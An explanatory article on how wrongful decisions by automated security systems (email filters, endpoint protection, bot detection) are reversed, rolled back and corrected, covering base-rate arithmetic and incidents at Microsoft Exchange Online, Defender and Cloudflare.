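# Reversing and Correcting Wrong Decisions by AI in Live Security Systems

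## What counts as a misclassification in a live security system, and what has to be undone?

A live security system monitors events as they happen, such as programs starting on a laptop, emails, card payments or people walking past a camera. It separates the harmless from the dangerous and acts on the result. Some systems only raise an alarm and leave the rest to a person. Many now hold back the message, cut the laptop off from the network or lock the account, and a person reviews the case later, if at all. The sorting relies partly on learned models, which are programs that derive their criteria from examples, and partly on rules that engineers write. Both make mistakes, and when they wrongly flag something as dangerous, the harm falls on someone innocent, such as an employee who cannot log in or a supplier whose invoice never arrives.

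The main systems differ in the action they take. Endpoint protection runs on individual computers and can quarantine a file, stop a program or isolate the whole machine. In a case Microsoft published, isolation came 128 seconds after the first alert. Email filtering moves suspect messages into quarantine or a junk folder, usually before the recipient sees them. Bot and web filtering blocks a visitor's request, or sets the visitor a test, before the website answers. Fraud control declines a payment or freezes the account behind it. Weapon detection software scans camera images for guns and alerts staff, who may call the police, as happened at Kenwood High School in Maryland when the software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Face recognition compares passing faces with a watch list and alerts a guard or officer, who may then stop the person. The camera software usually produces an alert and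 people carry out the action, while in the other systems the software often does both.

### Why organisations let software act first

Some attacks finish before a person can review them. Unit 42, the incident-response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, based its *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) on more than 750 intrusions it worked on in 2025. In the fastest quarter of these intrusions, attackers stole data within 72 minutes of getting in, down from 285 minutes in 2024. In 22% of incidents, they stole data in under an hour, so a security team that takes an hour to open an alert would have been too late.

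Palo Alto Networks sells automated response, and the report recommends "autonomous containment", so the publisher has an interest in making attacks look fast. Its sample also leans towards serious cases, since clients called Unit 42 only once a situation had escalated. The median time to data theft was two days, which leaves plenty of time for a person to respond. The company's launch post, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), applies the 72-minute figure to "the fastest cases", which is less precise than the report's own finding that a quarter of intrusions were at least that fast.

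CrowdStrike (2026), which sells endpoint protection, puts the average time for criminal groups to move from the first machine to a second at 29 minutes, with a fastest case of 27 seconds. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, gives a median of 22 seconds between a break-in and its hand-over to a second criminal group, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The hand-over is nearly instant because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, but the damage may come much later. In the same data, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11.

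Sophos (2026), which sells round-the-clock monitoring, found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. That is only moderately above the 76% of all hours that fall outside a forty-hour working week, but it means most ransomware arrives when an ordinary office has nobody monitoring its systems. Taken together, these numbers strongly support using automatic containment (steps that limit a suspected threat) against a fast minority of attacks and through the night, but they do not show that every security decision needs to happen in seconds.

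Microsoft's security system cut a computer at QNET, a direct-selling company, off from the network 128 seconds after the first alert, with no analyst involved. Two detectors fired at 09:23:20. The system took 102 seconds to correlate the alerts and choose a response, 14 to start the response, and 12 to cut off the machine. Microsoft published the case to promote a new feature, and the 128 seconds don't include the time between the user opening the malicious file, which its timeline puts between 08:30 and 09:22, and the first alert. Even so, an analyst would struggle to read the alerts in two minutes. If a harmless administrative script had set off the same detectors, the system would have disconnected the machine just as quickly.

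### From event to action

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice containing a link to a payment page. The email goes through six steps between arrival and quarantine, and a mistake can happen at any of them. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | What happens to the invoice | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The mail gateway records the sender, the text and the link | The gateway cannot inspect the payment page, which needs a login |
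| Features | Software turns the record into measurements, such as the age of the linked domain | A lookup fails and the software fills in "0 days old" |
| Score | A learned model turns the measurements into one number, here 0.93 for phishing | The model learned from past attacks to treat any new domain plus a payment request as fraud |
| Threshold | Anything above 0.90 counts as phishing | An administrator lowered the line from 0.95 after a bad week |
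| Policy | The organisation's settings tie "phishing" to quarantine, with no notice to the recipient | The settings impose quarantine where a warning banner would do |
| Action | The system moves the message | The system also moves every other message from the same supplier |

The recipient doesn't get the invoice in any of the rows, but the engineer has to fix a different problem in each. A wrong score from sound measurements is an error of the learned model, and its training has to be corrected. A false domain age is a fault in the data, and retraining the model would not fix the lookup that failed. Many filters also use hand-written rules that bypass the score, such as "quarantine any message whose link matches this pattern". When such a rule is too broad, somebody has to rewrite it.

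Public accounts often don't make clear which of these causes was responsible. In February 2026 Microsoft's hosted email service, Exchange Online, began quarantining legitimate messages as phishing. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026) quotes Microsoft blaming "ever-evolving criteria", which could mean either a learned model or a rule. Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026), gives an updated URL rule as the preliminary root cause. In May 2025 a learned model caused a similar episode in the same service by marking messages from Gmail as spam, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*. Faulty data can do as much harm as a faulty model or rule. One of the Cloudflare outages began with an oversized data file for a bot-detection model.

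The cause of a misclassification sometimes stays unclear. After an update on 30 April 2026, Microsoft's Defender security software flagged root certificates from the company DigiCert as malware. Root certificates are files a computer uses to decide which websites and programs to trust. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that administrators found the certificates missing from some Windows machines. DigiCert's own statement, *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* (Hanspal, 2026), attributes the mistake to Microsoft's "detection logic", which could mean a rule someone wrote or a pattern learned in training.

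Some products also mix these categories. Microsoft says its automatic containment combines the outputs of neural networks, decision trees, graph models and small language models with correlation across email, identity and device signals. When such a system isolates the wrong laptop, finding the faulty component requires a record of what each one contributed at the time.

### False positives, false negatives and the base rate

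A false positive is a harmless thing that the system judges to be a threat, and a false negative is a threat that it judges to be harmless. Microsoft's guidance for Defender for Endpoint uses essentially these definitions and adds a third case, the alert that is accurate but unimportant. An example would be an alert raised when a company's own testers run a real attack tool. Microsoft advises classifying such an alert as a true positive and then suppressing it. Calling it a false positive would put a wrong label into the feedback that helps train the product. Some bad outcomes don't involve a misclassification. If a supplier's invoice really did carry a slightly suspicious link and the policy locked the supplier out for a month, the judgement would be defensible, but the response would still need undoing.

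Much of the confusion about error comes from mixing up the false-positive rate and precision. The false-positive rate is the share of *harmless events* that set off an alarm, while precision is the share of *alarms* that are correct. Because real attacks are rare, a system can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision.

Take an organisation with 10 million events a day, 100 of them malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alarms. It also flags 0.1% of 9,999,900 harmless events, which comes to about 10,000 false alarms. Of roughly 10,100 alarms, then, about 1% are right. In general, with *b* for the share of events that are malicious (the base rate), *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate:

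precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Precision is low here because *b* is only 1 in 100,000. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one true alarm and leave precision at about 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, would raise precision to about 9%. For half the alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000, the same as the base rate.

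Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security. The fallacy is ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a positive test for it. Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false-positive rate, the share falls to 58%. At 100 false alarms a day, at most about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop caring well before false alarms reached that level. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits what intrusion detection can do. He acknowledged that his base rates were assumptions,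 and he had no measurements of how many false alarms a guard will tolerate, but the arithmetic holds for any rare threat.

If each of those 10,000 false alarms triggered an automatic action instead of wasting a minute of an analyst's time, the organisation would be isolating its own staff all day. Systems that act on their own therefore generally demand more evidence than systems that only alert. Suppose a further check passes 90% of the true alarms and 0.1% of the false ones. About 89 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, and precision rises from 1% to 90%. However, the system now acts on 89 of the day's 100 malicious events instead of 99. This calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic when both read the same data.

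Microsoft's containment works this way, joining many signals into one incident before it acts, and Microsoft claims a precision of 99% or higher on production data. The company sorted the true hits from the false ones itself and did not report how many actions the figure covers. One error in a hundred is good by the standards of this arithmetic, but a vendor that carried out 50,000 containments a year at that precision would still make up to 500 wrong ones. Precision also doesn't measure false negatives, which raise no alarm for anyone to check.

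### Four separate repairs

Fixing a false positive involves four separate jobs, often with different people in charge of them. In another version of the invoice example, a faulty new URL rule put the invoice in quarantine.

An *override* is a person's decision that replaces the system's, before or after the system has acted. For example, an analyst might see that a flagged file is an ordinary invoice and mark the verdict as wrong, but this may change only the record. In its Defender for Endpoint guidance, Microsoft has operators classify an alert in one part of the portal and undo the resulting action in another. An analyst who only classifies the alert has overridden the verdict, but the file stays in quarantine.

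Releasing the invoice is a *reversal*, which means undoing the effects of an action already taken. If an administrator releases the invoice but leaves the rule that caught it running, the rule will also catch next month's invoice from the same supplier.

The vendor might instead perform a *rollback*, putting an earlier version of a model, rule or data file back into live use. Restoring last week's rule lets new messages from the supplier through. The old invoice is still held, because the restored rule applies to arriving mail and nobody has set the system to recheck held messages. The vendor also loses the new rule's correct detections, so messages from attackers who hide their links in the new way can get through again.

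*Correction* means changing the system so that the same error does not recur. Here the engineers might narrow the rule so that it still catches disguised links but no longer flags the supplier's payment page. They can do this without a rollback, and can finish while the original invoice is still in quarantine. It is also possible for the vendor to roll back and an administrator to release every message, only for the next update to ship with the same flawed pattern.

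These jobs ran on different schedules in the Exchange Online incident, which began just after midnight UTC on 5 February 2026 and ended on the afternoon of 12 February, when Microsoft confirmed the release of the last held messages. Reversal was complete by then, but the longer-term correction was still under way because the company was reviewing how it introduces URL rules. Some harm can outlast all four repairs. IBTimes UK raised the possibility of missed payment deadlines and closed contract windows, and releasing an email a week late would not fix either. Harm that remains after a reversal is a *residual effect*, and it is likely to grow the longer a wrong action stands.

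## How is a wrong security action reversed once it has taken effect?

How much a reversal can restore depends on what the system did to the item. Quarantine moves a file or message into a protected store, so an administrator can put it back. After a deletion, someone has to restore the file from another copy. The table lists the step that reverses each of seven common actions.

| Action | Inverse step | What comes back | Residual effect |
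|---|---|---|---|
| File quarantine | Restore the file from quarantine | The file, in its original place | Work missed while the program was unavailable |
| File deletion | None; rebuild the file from a backup, a disk snapshot or the installer | A copy as old as the last record | Changes made since that record |
| Computer isolation | Reconnect the computer to the network | Network access | Broken transfers, missed backups and updates |
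| Account disabling | Enable the account again | The ability to sign in | Missed work, and jobs that failed because they ran under the account |
| Session revocation | None; the user signs in again | A new session | Unsaved work, and unattended programs that stay offline until someone signs them in |
| Email quarantine | Release the message to its recipients | The message, late | Missed deadlines, and messages that expired before anyone released them |
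| Address block | Remove the address from the block list | New connections | Visitors who gave up, and copies of the block in other systems |

The rows on computers, accounts, sessions and addresses describe how such controls generally work, but products differ. The example below uses the file and email steps because Microsoft documents them in detail.

A single wrong verdict can set off several actions, and each has to be reversed separately. Microsoft lists six that Defender for Endpoint can take automatically: quarantining a file, removing a registry key (a stored Windows setting), killing a process, stopping a service, disabling a driver and removing a scheduled task. If Defender quarantines a backup program and also removes the task that starts it every night, restoring the file alone won't restart the nightly backups. The administrator has to undo both actions in the Action center,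 the page that lists what Defender has done.

The Action center can undo most kinds of automatic action, but it cannot undo anything an analyst did through Live Response, Microsoft's tool for working on a computer remotely. This is probably because there is no ready-made way to reverse an analyst's own commands.

### The order of a reversal

Suppose a detection update makes Defender quarantine a company's payroll program on 40 computers. The safest order for the administrator is to confirm the error, stop further actions, add a narrow exception, find every affected item, release them, check that they work, and tell the people affected.

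The administrator first confirms that the file is harmless, because releasing a real threat can do more damage than holding a harmless file for another hour. They can check whether the file carries the payroll vendor's digital signature and matches the version the company installed. If all 40 alerts arrived just after the update, the update probably caused them. The administrator can also send the file to Microsoft, which rescans every submission immediately and passes it to an analyst if nobody has judged it before. Microsoft gives priority to files that could affect many computers and to customers with enterprise contracts, so a small firm with a rare in-house program may wait longest.

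The second step is to keep a 41st computer from losing the program while it is being restored to the first 40. Turning off automatic response entirely would do this, but Microsoft advises against doing so because of a false positive, since analysts would have more alerts to handle. A narrower option is to put only the faulty rule into audit mode, where it records what it would have blocked without blocking it.

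The exception should be in place before the program is released, because the next scan can quarantine it again if the detection still matches it. Microsoft's guide is inconsistent about this order. It lists an "allow" indicator, an entry that makes Defender leave an item alone, among the first responses to a false alert, but its main sequence deals with exceptions only after undoing the actions. An administrator who follows that sequence may have to release the same file twice.

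An exception also has to apply to the component that made the mistake. Defender has several components, and an exclusion for its antivirus component has no effect on the others. Each alert lists its detection source, and Microsoft gives a separate workaround for each source. The narrowest exception for a file is usually one based on its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's exact contents, so it exempts only one version of the payroll program. Excluding the folder would also exempt any malware that someone later saved there.

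Finding the affected files is fairly easy in Defender, because the Action center can extend an undo to every other instance of the same file. Email takes more work, because checking one mailbox doesn't show what happened in the others. In a Microsoft forum thread, *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, an administrator described messages that reached one recipient but were quarantined for another.

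Microsoft's filter can also remove a message after delivery, through a feature called zero-hour auto purge. Microsoft does not record these removals as system actions in the mailbox audit log, where an investigator might look first. The administrator has to filter for them in Threat Explorer, a separate search tool.

To release a quarantined file, the administrator selects its entry in the Action center and presses Undo. If no Undo button appears, the Action center cannot reverse that action. Microsoft also provides a command that restores files on one computer at a time, but it restores every file that the organisation's custom blocks quarantined there in the past 30 days, including any real malware. A file that came from a shared network folder may not be restorable if the temporary login to that folder has expired.

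Microsoft lets an administrator release a quarantined email to all or some of its original recipients. An email in the junk folder only needs to be moved to the inbox.

Verifying an undo means starting the payroll program, running another scan to see whether Defender acts on it again, and asking a few users whether it works. For email, it means asking recipients whether the message arrived. The portal can show the undo as successful while the program still fails, for example because a service it depends on is still stopped.

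The people affected need to know that the verdict was wrong because they may have acted on it, for example by uninstalling a program or telling a supplier that its account looked hacked. They also need to know how to request the release of a quarantined item, which varies between organisations and changes over time. According to CU Anschutz's *Quarantine Email Settings Update*, the University of Colorado's medical campus planned to remove the "Request Release" button from Microsoft's quarantine emails on 18 February 2026 and have users forward the notification instead.

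Attackers imitate these notices. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Warns of Coordinated Phishing Campaign Leveraging M365* reported that, after a long Microsoft 365 outage, attackers sent emails claiming that recipients' messages would disappear within 24 hours unless they clicked a link to restore them. Misclassification did not cause the outage, but the trick would work equally well after a wrongful quarantine. Endicott reported in *Microsoft's Outlook outage didn't take long to become phishing bait* that Microsoft had already delivered every delayed message, and passed on its reminder that genuine service notices never send people to outside websites to recover mail. An organisation can protect its staff by writing notices that tell them where to look and contain no links or deadlines.

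Urgency can justify changing the order. If payroll has to run by noon, the administrator can confirm the error, add the exception and release the program on one finance computer before looking for the other 39. This also tests the exception on a single machine.

### The Exchange Online quarantine of February 2026

Exchange Online incident EX1227432 lasted 7 days and 13½ hours, from 00:26 UTC on 5 February to 14:00 UTC on 12 February. A heuristic (hand-written) rule caused it, not a learned model. Microsoft had updated its detection to catch new kinds of credential phishing, where emails lure people into typing their passwords on fake pages. A logic error made the system treat thousands of legitimate web addresses as phishing links.

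Those details come from *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), a second-hand summary of BleepingComputer's 18 February report on Microsoft's preliminary findings. They are consistent with the closing notice, in which Microsoft blamed an updated URL rule.

Besides quarantining email, the error stopped people from opening links in emails and Teams messages and sent administrators false warnings that a user had clicked on a potentially malicious link. An administrator who believes such a warning may reset the user's password or disable the account, and releasing the email later will not undo either action.

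Such side effects are common when a filter misjudges web addresses. Cyber Security News described the same false click warnings in an earlier incident, MO1148487, where an anti-spam mechanism misread addresses nested inside other addresses. In another, MO255463, legitimate addresses were mistakenly included in Microsoft's detection rules. MSPoweruser's *MO255463* reported that alerts and automated investigations increased and that Threat Explorer listed legitimate emails as malicious. A full reversal therefore also has to correct the security records, so that analysts who search them later don't find evidence of attacks that never happened.

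In February 2026, Microsoft had to stop quarantining legitimate emails and release those it had already quarantined. The table follows both tasks through Microsoft's updates, which the status-monitoring service IsDown preserved in *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026).

| Date in February | Stopping new quarantines | Releasing held mail |
|---|---|---|
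| 5 | Microsoft adds the affected addresses to an allow list | Not yet begun |
| 6 | Microsoft expects new messages to arrive normally | Release begins |
| 7 | Some users report fresh quarantines; Microsoft names the URL rule as the preliminary cause | Release continues |
| 9 | Microsoft finds a fault that prevents it from unblocking some addresses | Further release has to wait for a fix |
| 11 | Unblocking continues | Some users see held mail return |
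| 12 | Microsoft confirms that the quarantines have stopped | Microsoft releases the rest in stages and reviews a last small portion |

Microsoft first tried using an allow list to make exceptions to the rule. About 17 hours after the fault began, it reported adding the addresses it knew about, and it planned to test the result with a subset of users. Users were still reporting new quarantines early on 7 February, probably because the rule was still running and matching addresses that nobody had listed yet. An allow list works well when a filter misjudges one supplier's payment page, but poorly when a rule misjudges thousands of addresses, because engineers may learn about an address only after the rule has blocked it.

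Microsoft started releasing quarantined messages on 6 February, so some reached their recipients days earlier than if it had waited for the quarantines to stop. But new messages kept entering quarantine during the release, so Microsoft could not know how much work remained. It did not confirm that the quarantines had stopped until 12 February, about seven days after they began.

Additional bugs in Microsoft's security signature systems, which distribute detection rules, delayed the rollback of the faulty rule, according to the summary of BleepingComputer's report. These bugs may be the problem that Microsoft announced on 9 February, when it could not unblock some legitimate addresses and had to fix that before releasing more mail. The dates fit, but neither account links the two.

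The official end time may also be slightly early. Microsoft put it at 14:00 UTC on 12 February, but IsDown logged an update at 16:46 that day in which Microsoft was still reviewing a small portion of quarantined messages. Microsoft had not disclosed how many users the incident affected.

A wrongly quarantined email can be released only until the system deletes it. Exchange Online usually does this after 15 to 30 days, according to BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2026), an article on a German technology blog. With a 15-day limit, a message quarantined on the first morning of the incident had half its time left when the incident ended. If the fault had lasted twice as long, such messages could have been permanently lost, and nobody might have noticed. One reader told BornCity about a filtering problem that month in which the recipient could not see the quarantined mail and the sender got no error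 message, though he could not supply screenshots.

### A learned model with a similar fault

In the Gmail incident that began at 09:24 UTC on 25 April 2025 (EX1064599), a learned model marked messages as spam because they resembled those in spam attacks, according to Microsoft's explanation in Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam*. Such a match depends on everything the model has learned, so engineers have no single line of logic to correct. Microsoft instead restored the previous model and reported on 1 May that this had resolved the false positives (BornCity, *Exchange Online*, 2025). Until then, administrators could write their own allow rules for Gmail.

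Restoring one earlier model is simpler than unblocking thousands of addresses, yet the 2025 incident still lasted about six days. Messages the faulty model had already misfiled also had to be moved, and the difficulty depended on where they had gone. Digitpatrox reported that they went to the junk folder, where recipients could find them without help, while BornCity reported that they went to quarantine, where an administrator might have had to release them. Both reports may be right, since the forum thread about Gmail messages also describes quarantine.

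In June and July 2024, Exchange Online's phishing detection misread the creation dates of some domains and flagged legitimate email, according to IBTimes UK, which cites the news site WinBuzzer. Knowing the cause of such an error helps the administrator find the affected mail. The search can start with the misjudged links if a URL rule was faulty, with the sender's address and the dates if the Gmail model was at fault, and with the domains if their creation dates were misread.

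### The Defender shortcut deletions of January 2023

On 13 January 2023, Microsoft Defender began deleting application shortcuts from Windows computers. Shortcuts are the small files behind the icons on the desktop, Start menu and taskbar. The cause was again a rule, not a learned model's judgement. The rule, "Block Win32 API calls from Office macro", is meant to stop small programs inside Office documents from calling Windows functions directly. According to Microsoft's *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (2023), a faulty update made the rule's detection logic also match ordinary shortcuts, which Defender then deleted. Only computers that had the rule in block mode and installed one of four faulty updates lost shortcuts. BornCity's *ASRmageddon* (2023) reported that home users were among those affected.

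Microsoft stopped the deletions fairly quickly by advising customers to switch the rule to audit mode and then issuing a corrected update, after which they could safely return the rule to block mode. But the update did not restore the deleted shortcuts. Defender had deleted the files instead of quarantining them, so administrators could not restore them from quarantine.

Microsoft treated fixing the fault and restoring users' shortcuts as separate jobs in its public notices. The fault began at 08:51 UTC, according to AppRiver (2023), an IT provider that reposts Microsoft's notices. Microsoft marked it as resolved on its Windows health page about 13 hours later, at 21:40 UTC, although WinCentral (2023) noted that users still had to recreate their shortcuts. A week later, on 20 January, Microsoft's other notice still gave the status as "Restoring Service". An administrator who read only the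 Windows page could have concluded that no work remained.

Before rebuilding anything, administrators had to find out which computers had lost shortcuts. Defender had logged its blocks, and Microsoft published search queries that listed each block since 13 January with the computer, file name and folder. Customers on some of the cheaper licences, including Defender for Business, did not have the search tool and had to run a script on individual computers instead.

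Microsoft then supplied a recovery script. Its best source was volume shadow copies, which are snapshots that Windows takes of a disk. If a snapshot from before the deletion existed, the script could copy the original shortcuts from it, along with saved web links from the desktop and Favorites folders. The script could also create new shortcuts for a built-in list of common programs. Administrators could extend this list by adding the name of a shortcut and the program it should open. A second tool rebuilt the taskbar, including the icons each user had pinned for individual Chrome and Edge profiles.

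Users could also run the repair function built into programs such as Microsoft 365, Edge and Visual Studio, which recreates missing shortcuts one program at a time.

The recovery tools also needed fixes. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* refers to version 1.1 of the script, and Microsoft had reached version 5.0 by 23 January, ten days after the deletions. By then the script used snapshots by default, handled computers in other languages better and recovered more shortcuts. Users still had to sign out and back in before the changes took effect, and some had to run the taskbar tool twice.

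Microsoft promised to recreate Start menu links for only "a significant sub-set" of the affected applications. On a computer without a usable snapshot, the script could make only standard shortcuts for the programs on its list. Users had to remember and remake any shortcuts they had created themselves, such as one that opened a particular spreadsheet.

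## How is a faulty model, rule or data file withdrawn from live use?

Besides releasing wrongly blocked items, engineers have to take the faulty rule out of service. They can do this quickly with a rollback, which restores an earlier version, or a kill switch, which turns off one rule, model or feature across a whole system. The kill switch is simpler because it needs no earlier version, but it removes whatever protection the rule was giving. A rollback keeps most of that protection, as long as a working earlier version exists and is still compatible with the rest of the system.

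### What a rollback has to restore

A detection model depends on several other parts, so restoring the model alone can cause new errors. Suppose engineers move an email filter from version 12 of its phishing model to version 13, find that the new version blocks invoices, and go back to version 12. The invented cases below show what can happen if they forget to restore one of the other parts.

| Part left as version 13 needed it | What goes wrong |
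|---|---|
| Features | The newer software gives a domain's age in weeks, but version 12 expects days, so a two-year-old domain looks 104 days old |
| Threshold | The line stays at 0.97, which suited version 13's higher scores, so phishing that version 12 scores at 0.93 gets through |
| Hand-written rules | Engineers deleted a rule because version 13 caught the same attack, but version 12 doesn't catch it |
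| Input format | The newer data file has 61 columns and the older program has room for 60, so the program misreads the file or crashes |

The vendor can avoid these mistakes by storing the model, features, threshold, rules and input format as one numbered bundle and always restoring the whole bundle. It should also test the bundle as a whole, because parts that pass their own tests can still fail to work together. For example, CrowdStrike's failure of July 2024 began when a rule file expected 21 inputs but the program supplied 20.

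Engineers also need to know which bundle to restore. This is usually the last-known-good copy, meaning the most recent version that ran without trouble for a set time. A new version should replace that copy only after it has met the same test. Keeping only the previous file as a backup is not enough when a system produces files automatically. Cloudflare rebuilds one of its data files every five minutes, so if its machines kept only the two latest files, two bad files in a row would erase the last good one within ten minutes.

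Some errors take days to find, so the vendor needs older copies as well. If a filter received a new model every day and an incident lasted six days, as Gmail's did in 2025, the vendor would need a copy about six versions old. Each machine should also keep its own good copy, in case the faulty update cuts it off from the server that stores the others.

### Why security updates go out so fast

Vendors usually release ordinary software in stages, starting with a small share of machines and widening the release only while those machines keep working properly. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a repair plan published after two large outages, describes this process for the company's own programs. Each team defines in advance which measurements count as success or failure, how the release will widen, and what to do if something goes wrong. A new version first handles employees' traffic, then free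 customers' traffic, then growing shares of everyone else's. If a measurement indicates failure at any stage, the system automatically restores the old version.

Detection rules and data have often skipped these stages. Several times a day, CrowdStrike updates the files that describe suspicious behaviour, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). When a Cloudflare customer creates a security rule, it reaches 90% of Cloudflare's servers within seconds, and Cloudflare's engineers used the same system for their own changes. Vendors hurry because attackers keep changing their methods. If an update takes six hours to reach the last group of customers, that group is exposed for six hours to an attack the vendor already knows how to stop.

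After its two outages, Cloudflare concluded that near-instant delivery is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Both outages support that conclusion, since neither triggering change was an urgent response to an attack.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and blocking attacks. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program, and customers write rules that block requests based on that score. The model relies on a feature file, which normally lists about 60 traits for it to consider.

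The company's own account, Cloudflare (2025), traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The program that builds the feature file requested a list of columns without specifying which database to look in. It previously had access to only one database, but the change also gave it access to the underlying tables in a second, so the list included duplicates. These pushed the file past 200 features, the maximum for which Cloudflare's traffic-handling software had reserved memory.

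Cloudflare's figures are not quite consistent. It says the number of rows more than doubled, but the normal 60 features would have to more than triple to exceed the limit of 200. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, an independent retelling, gives the same limit and normal usage, and says the query returned twice as many results.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an older version of its proxy, the program that handles their traffic, to a newer one. The newer proxy crashed when it read the oversized file, so visitors saw error pages. The older proxy kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots therefore had many false positives, while those who did not use it in their rules were unaffected.

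The software put a zero where those visitors' scores should have been, a false value like the domain age in the invoice example. The learned model did not misjudge the visitors, because it had not produced a proper score for them. If the older proxy had marked the score as missing, customers could have written a separate rule for that case.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the database change |
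| 11:28 | The first errors reach customers' visitors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Engineers open an incident call |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two dependent services off the newer proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger and focus on restoring an earlier one |
| 14:24 | Engineers stop the release of new files and confirm that the old file works |
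| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the whole network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | The last affected services recover |

Choosing a rollback took 126 minutes from the first automated detection, and the main recovery took another 53 minutes. A faster rollback tool could have saved some of those 53 minutes, but most of the delay came from not knowing what to roll back.

The fault was hard to diagnose mainly because the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers were applying the database change gradually, so every five minutes the network could receive a good or bad feature file, depending on which part of the database had produced it. The gradual change made the fault harder to recognise, while each file still went to the whole network at once.

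This pattern looked more like an attack than an internal error, and Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks. Its public status page, which another company hosted, then went down by coincidence, and some engineers suspected that an attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's own systems. The first symptoms appeared in a storage service that depended on the proxy, so the team spent time trying to repair that service. An alarm on the number of rows in the feature file would probably have led them to the cause much sooner.

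To roll back the file, engineers first stopped the automatic production of feature files, because a new bad file could otherwise have replaced the good one within minutes. They then manually placed an earlier file in the distribution queue and forced the proxy to restart. They spent the remaining two and a half hours restarting other services and handling the surge of returning traffic.

During the outage, many customers could not log in to the control panel to switch off the rules that were blocking their visitors. The login page uses Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile had failed. Customers could still change settings if they were already logged in or had an API token, which lets a program make changes without the login page. The login problems lasted from 11:30 to 13:10 and returned from 14:40 to 15:30, when a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the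 control panel. An organisation that depends on such a service would do well to create a token in advance and store it safely.

The outage also made Cloudflare's spam detection less accurate, because its email filter temporarily lost a source of information about the reputation of internet addresses. The company observed no critical effect on customers.

### The kill switch that failed on 5 December 2025

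Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was trying to protect its customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's web firewall holds part of each request in memory to check for attack code, and engineers were raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. They released that change in stages. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, so they decided to turn it off. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, and they had a kill switch for disabling it.

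In an outage described by Cloudflare (2025), engineers applied a kill switch to a rule whose action was "execute", which makes the firewall run a second set of rules. The kill switch correctly skipped the second set, but the firewall still looked for its results, found nothing where it expected a list, and crashed. According to the company, engineers had used the kill switch several times before and followed their standard procedure, but nobody had ever applied it to an "execute" rule. The bug had gone unnoticed for many years.

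Websites that used the older proxy together with Cloudflare's managed rules returned errors to almost every request. These sites accounted for about 28% of the HTTP (web) traffic that Cloudflare handles. The failure began at 08:47 UTC and reached its full extent within a minute. Engineers declared an incident at 08:50 after automated alerts, and reversed the change at 09:11. Traffic recovered at 09:12, 25 minutes after the failure began.

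Recovery was much faster than in November, probably because the errors began as soon as someone made a deliberate change, so engineers had an obvious cause to check. The configuration system also helped, because it could deliver the reversal as quickly as it had delivered the fault. But using that system had also made the outage larger, because it sent the order to turn off a test tool that nobody needed at the time to every server at once. The urgent change, the bigger memory limit, was going out in stages.

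A kill switch is code, so it can fail too. It may even be more likely than other code to contain undetected faults, because engineers use it rarely and usually under pressure. The Surfing Complexity blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) strongly supports kill switches but points out that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create new ways to fail. This risk is a good reason to test a kill switch on every type of rule it might have to disable, rather than to remove it.

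Engineers could also apply the switch at one location for a few minutes before using it everywhere. In December, alerts arrived within three minutes, so a five-minute pause might have confined the fault to that location. But when a rule is blocking innocent people, the pause keeps those at other locations blocked for five minutes longer. A pause therefore makes more sense when the switch is turning off something harmless, as it was here, than when a rule is already doing serious damage.

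### Should a broken security control fail open or closed?

Engineers can limit the damage from a bad file before anyone decides to withdraw it, by choosing in advance what the software does when it can't read the file. A control that fails open lets everything through, one that fails closed blocks everything, and one that fails stale keeps using the last version known to work.

Failing stale is usually the best first choice. If Cloudflare's proxies had rejected the oversized file in November and kept the 11:00 version, the bot model's list would have been three and a half hours old by the time the main outage ended. The model might have missed some new bots, but the websites would have stayed up. Cloudflare says in *Code Orange* that the proxy could also have let requests through with an acceptable default score, even after the bot module crashed.

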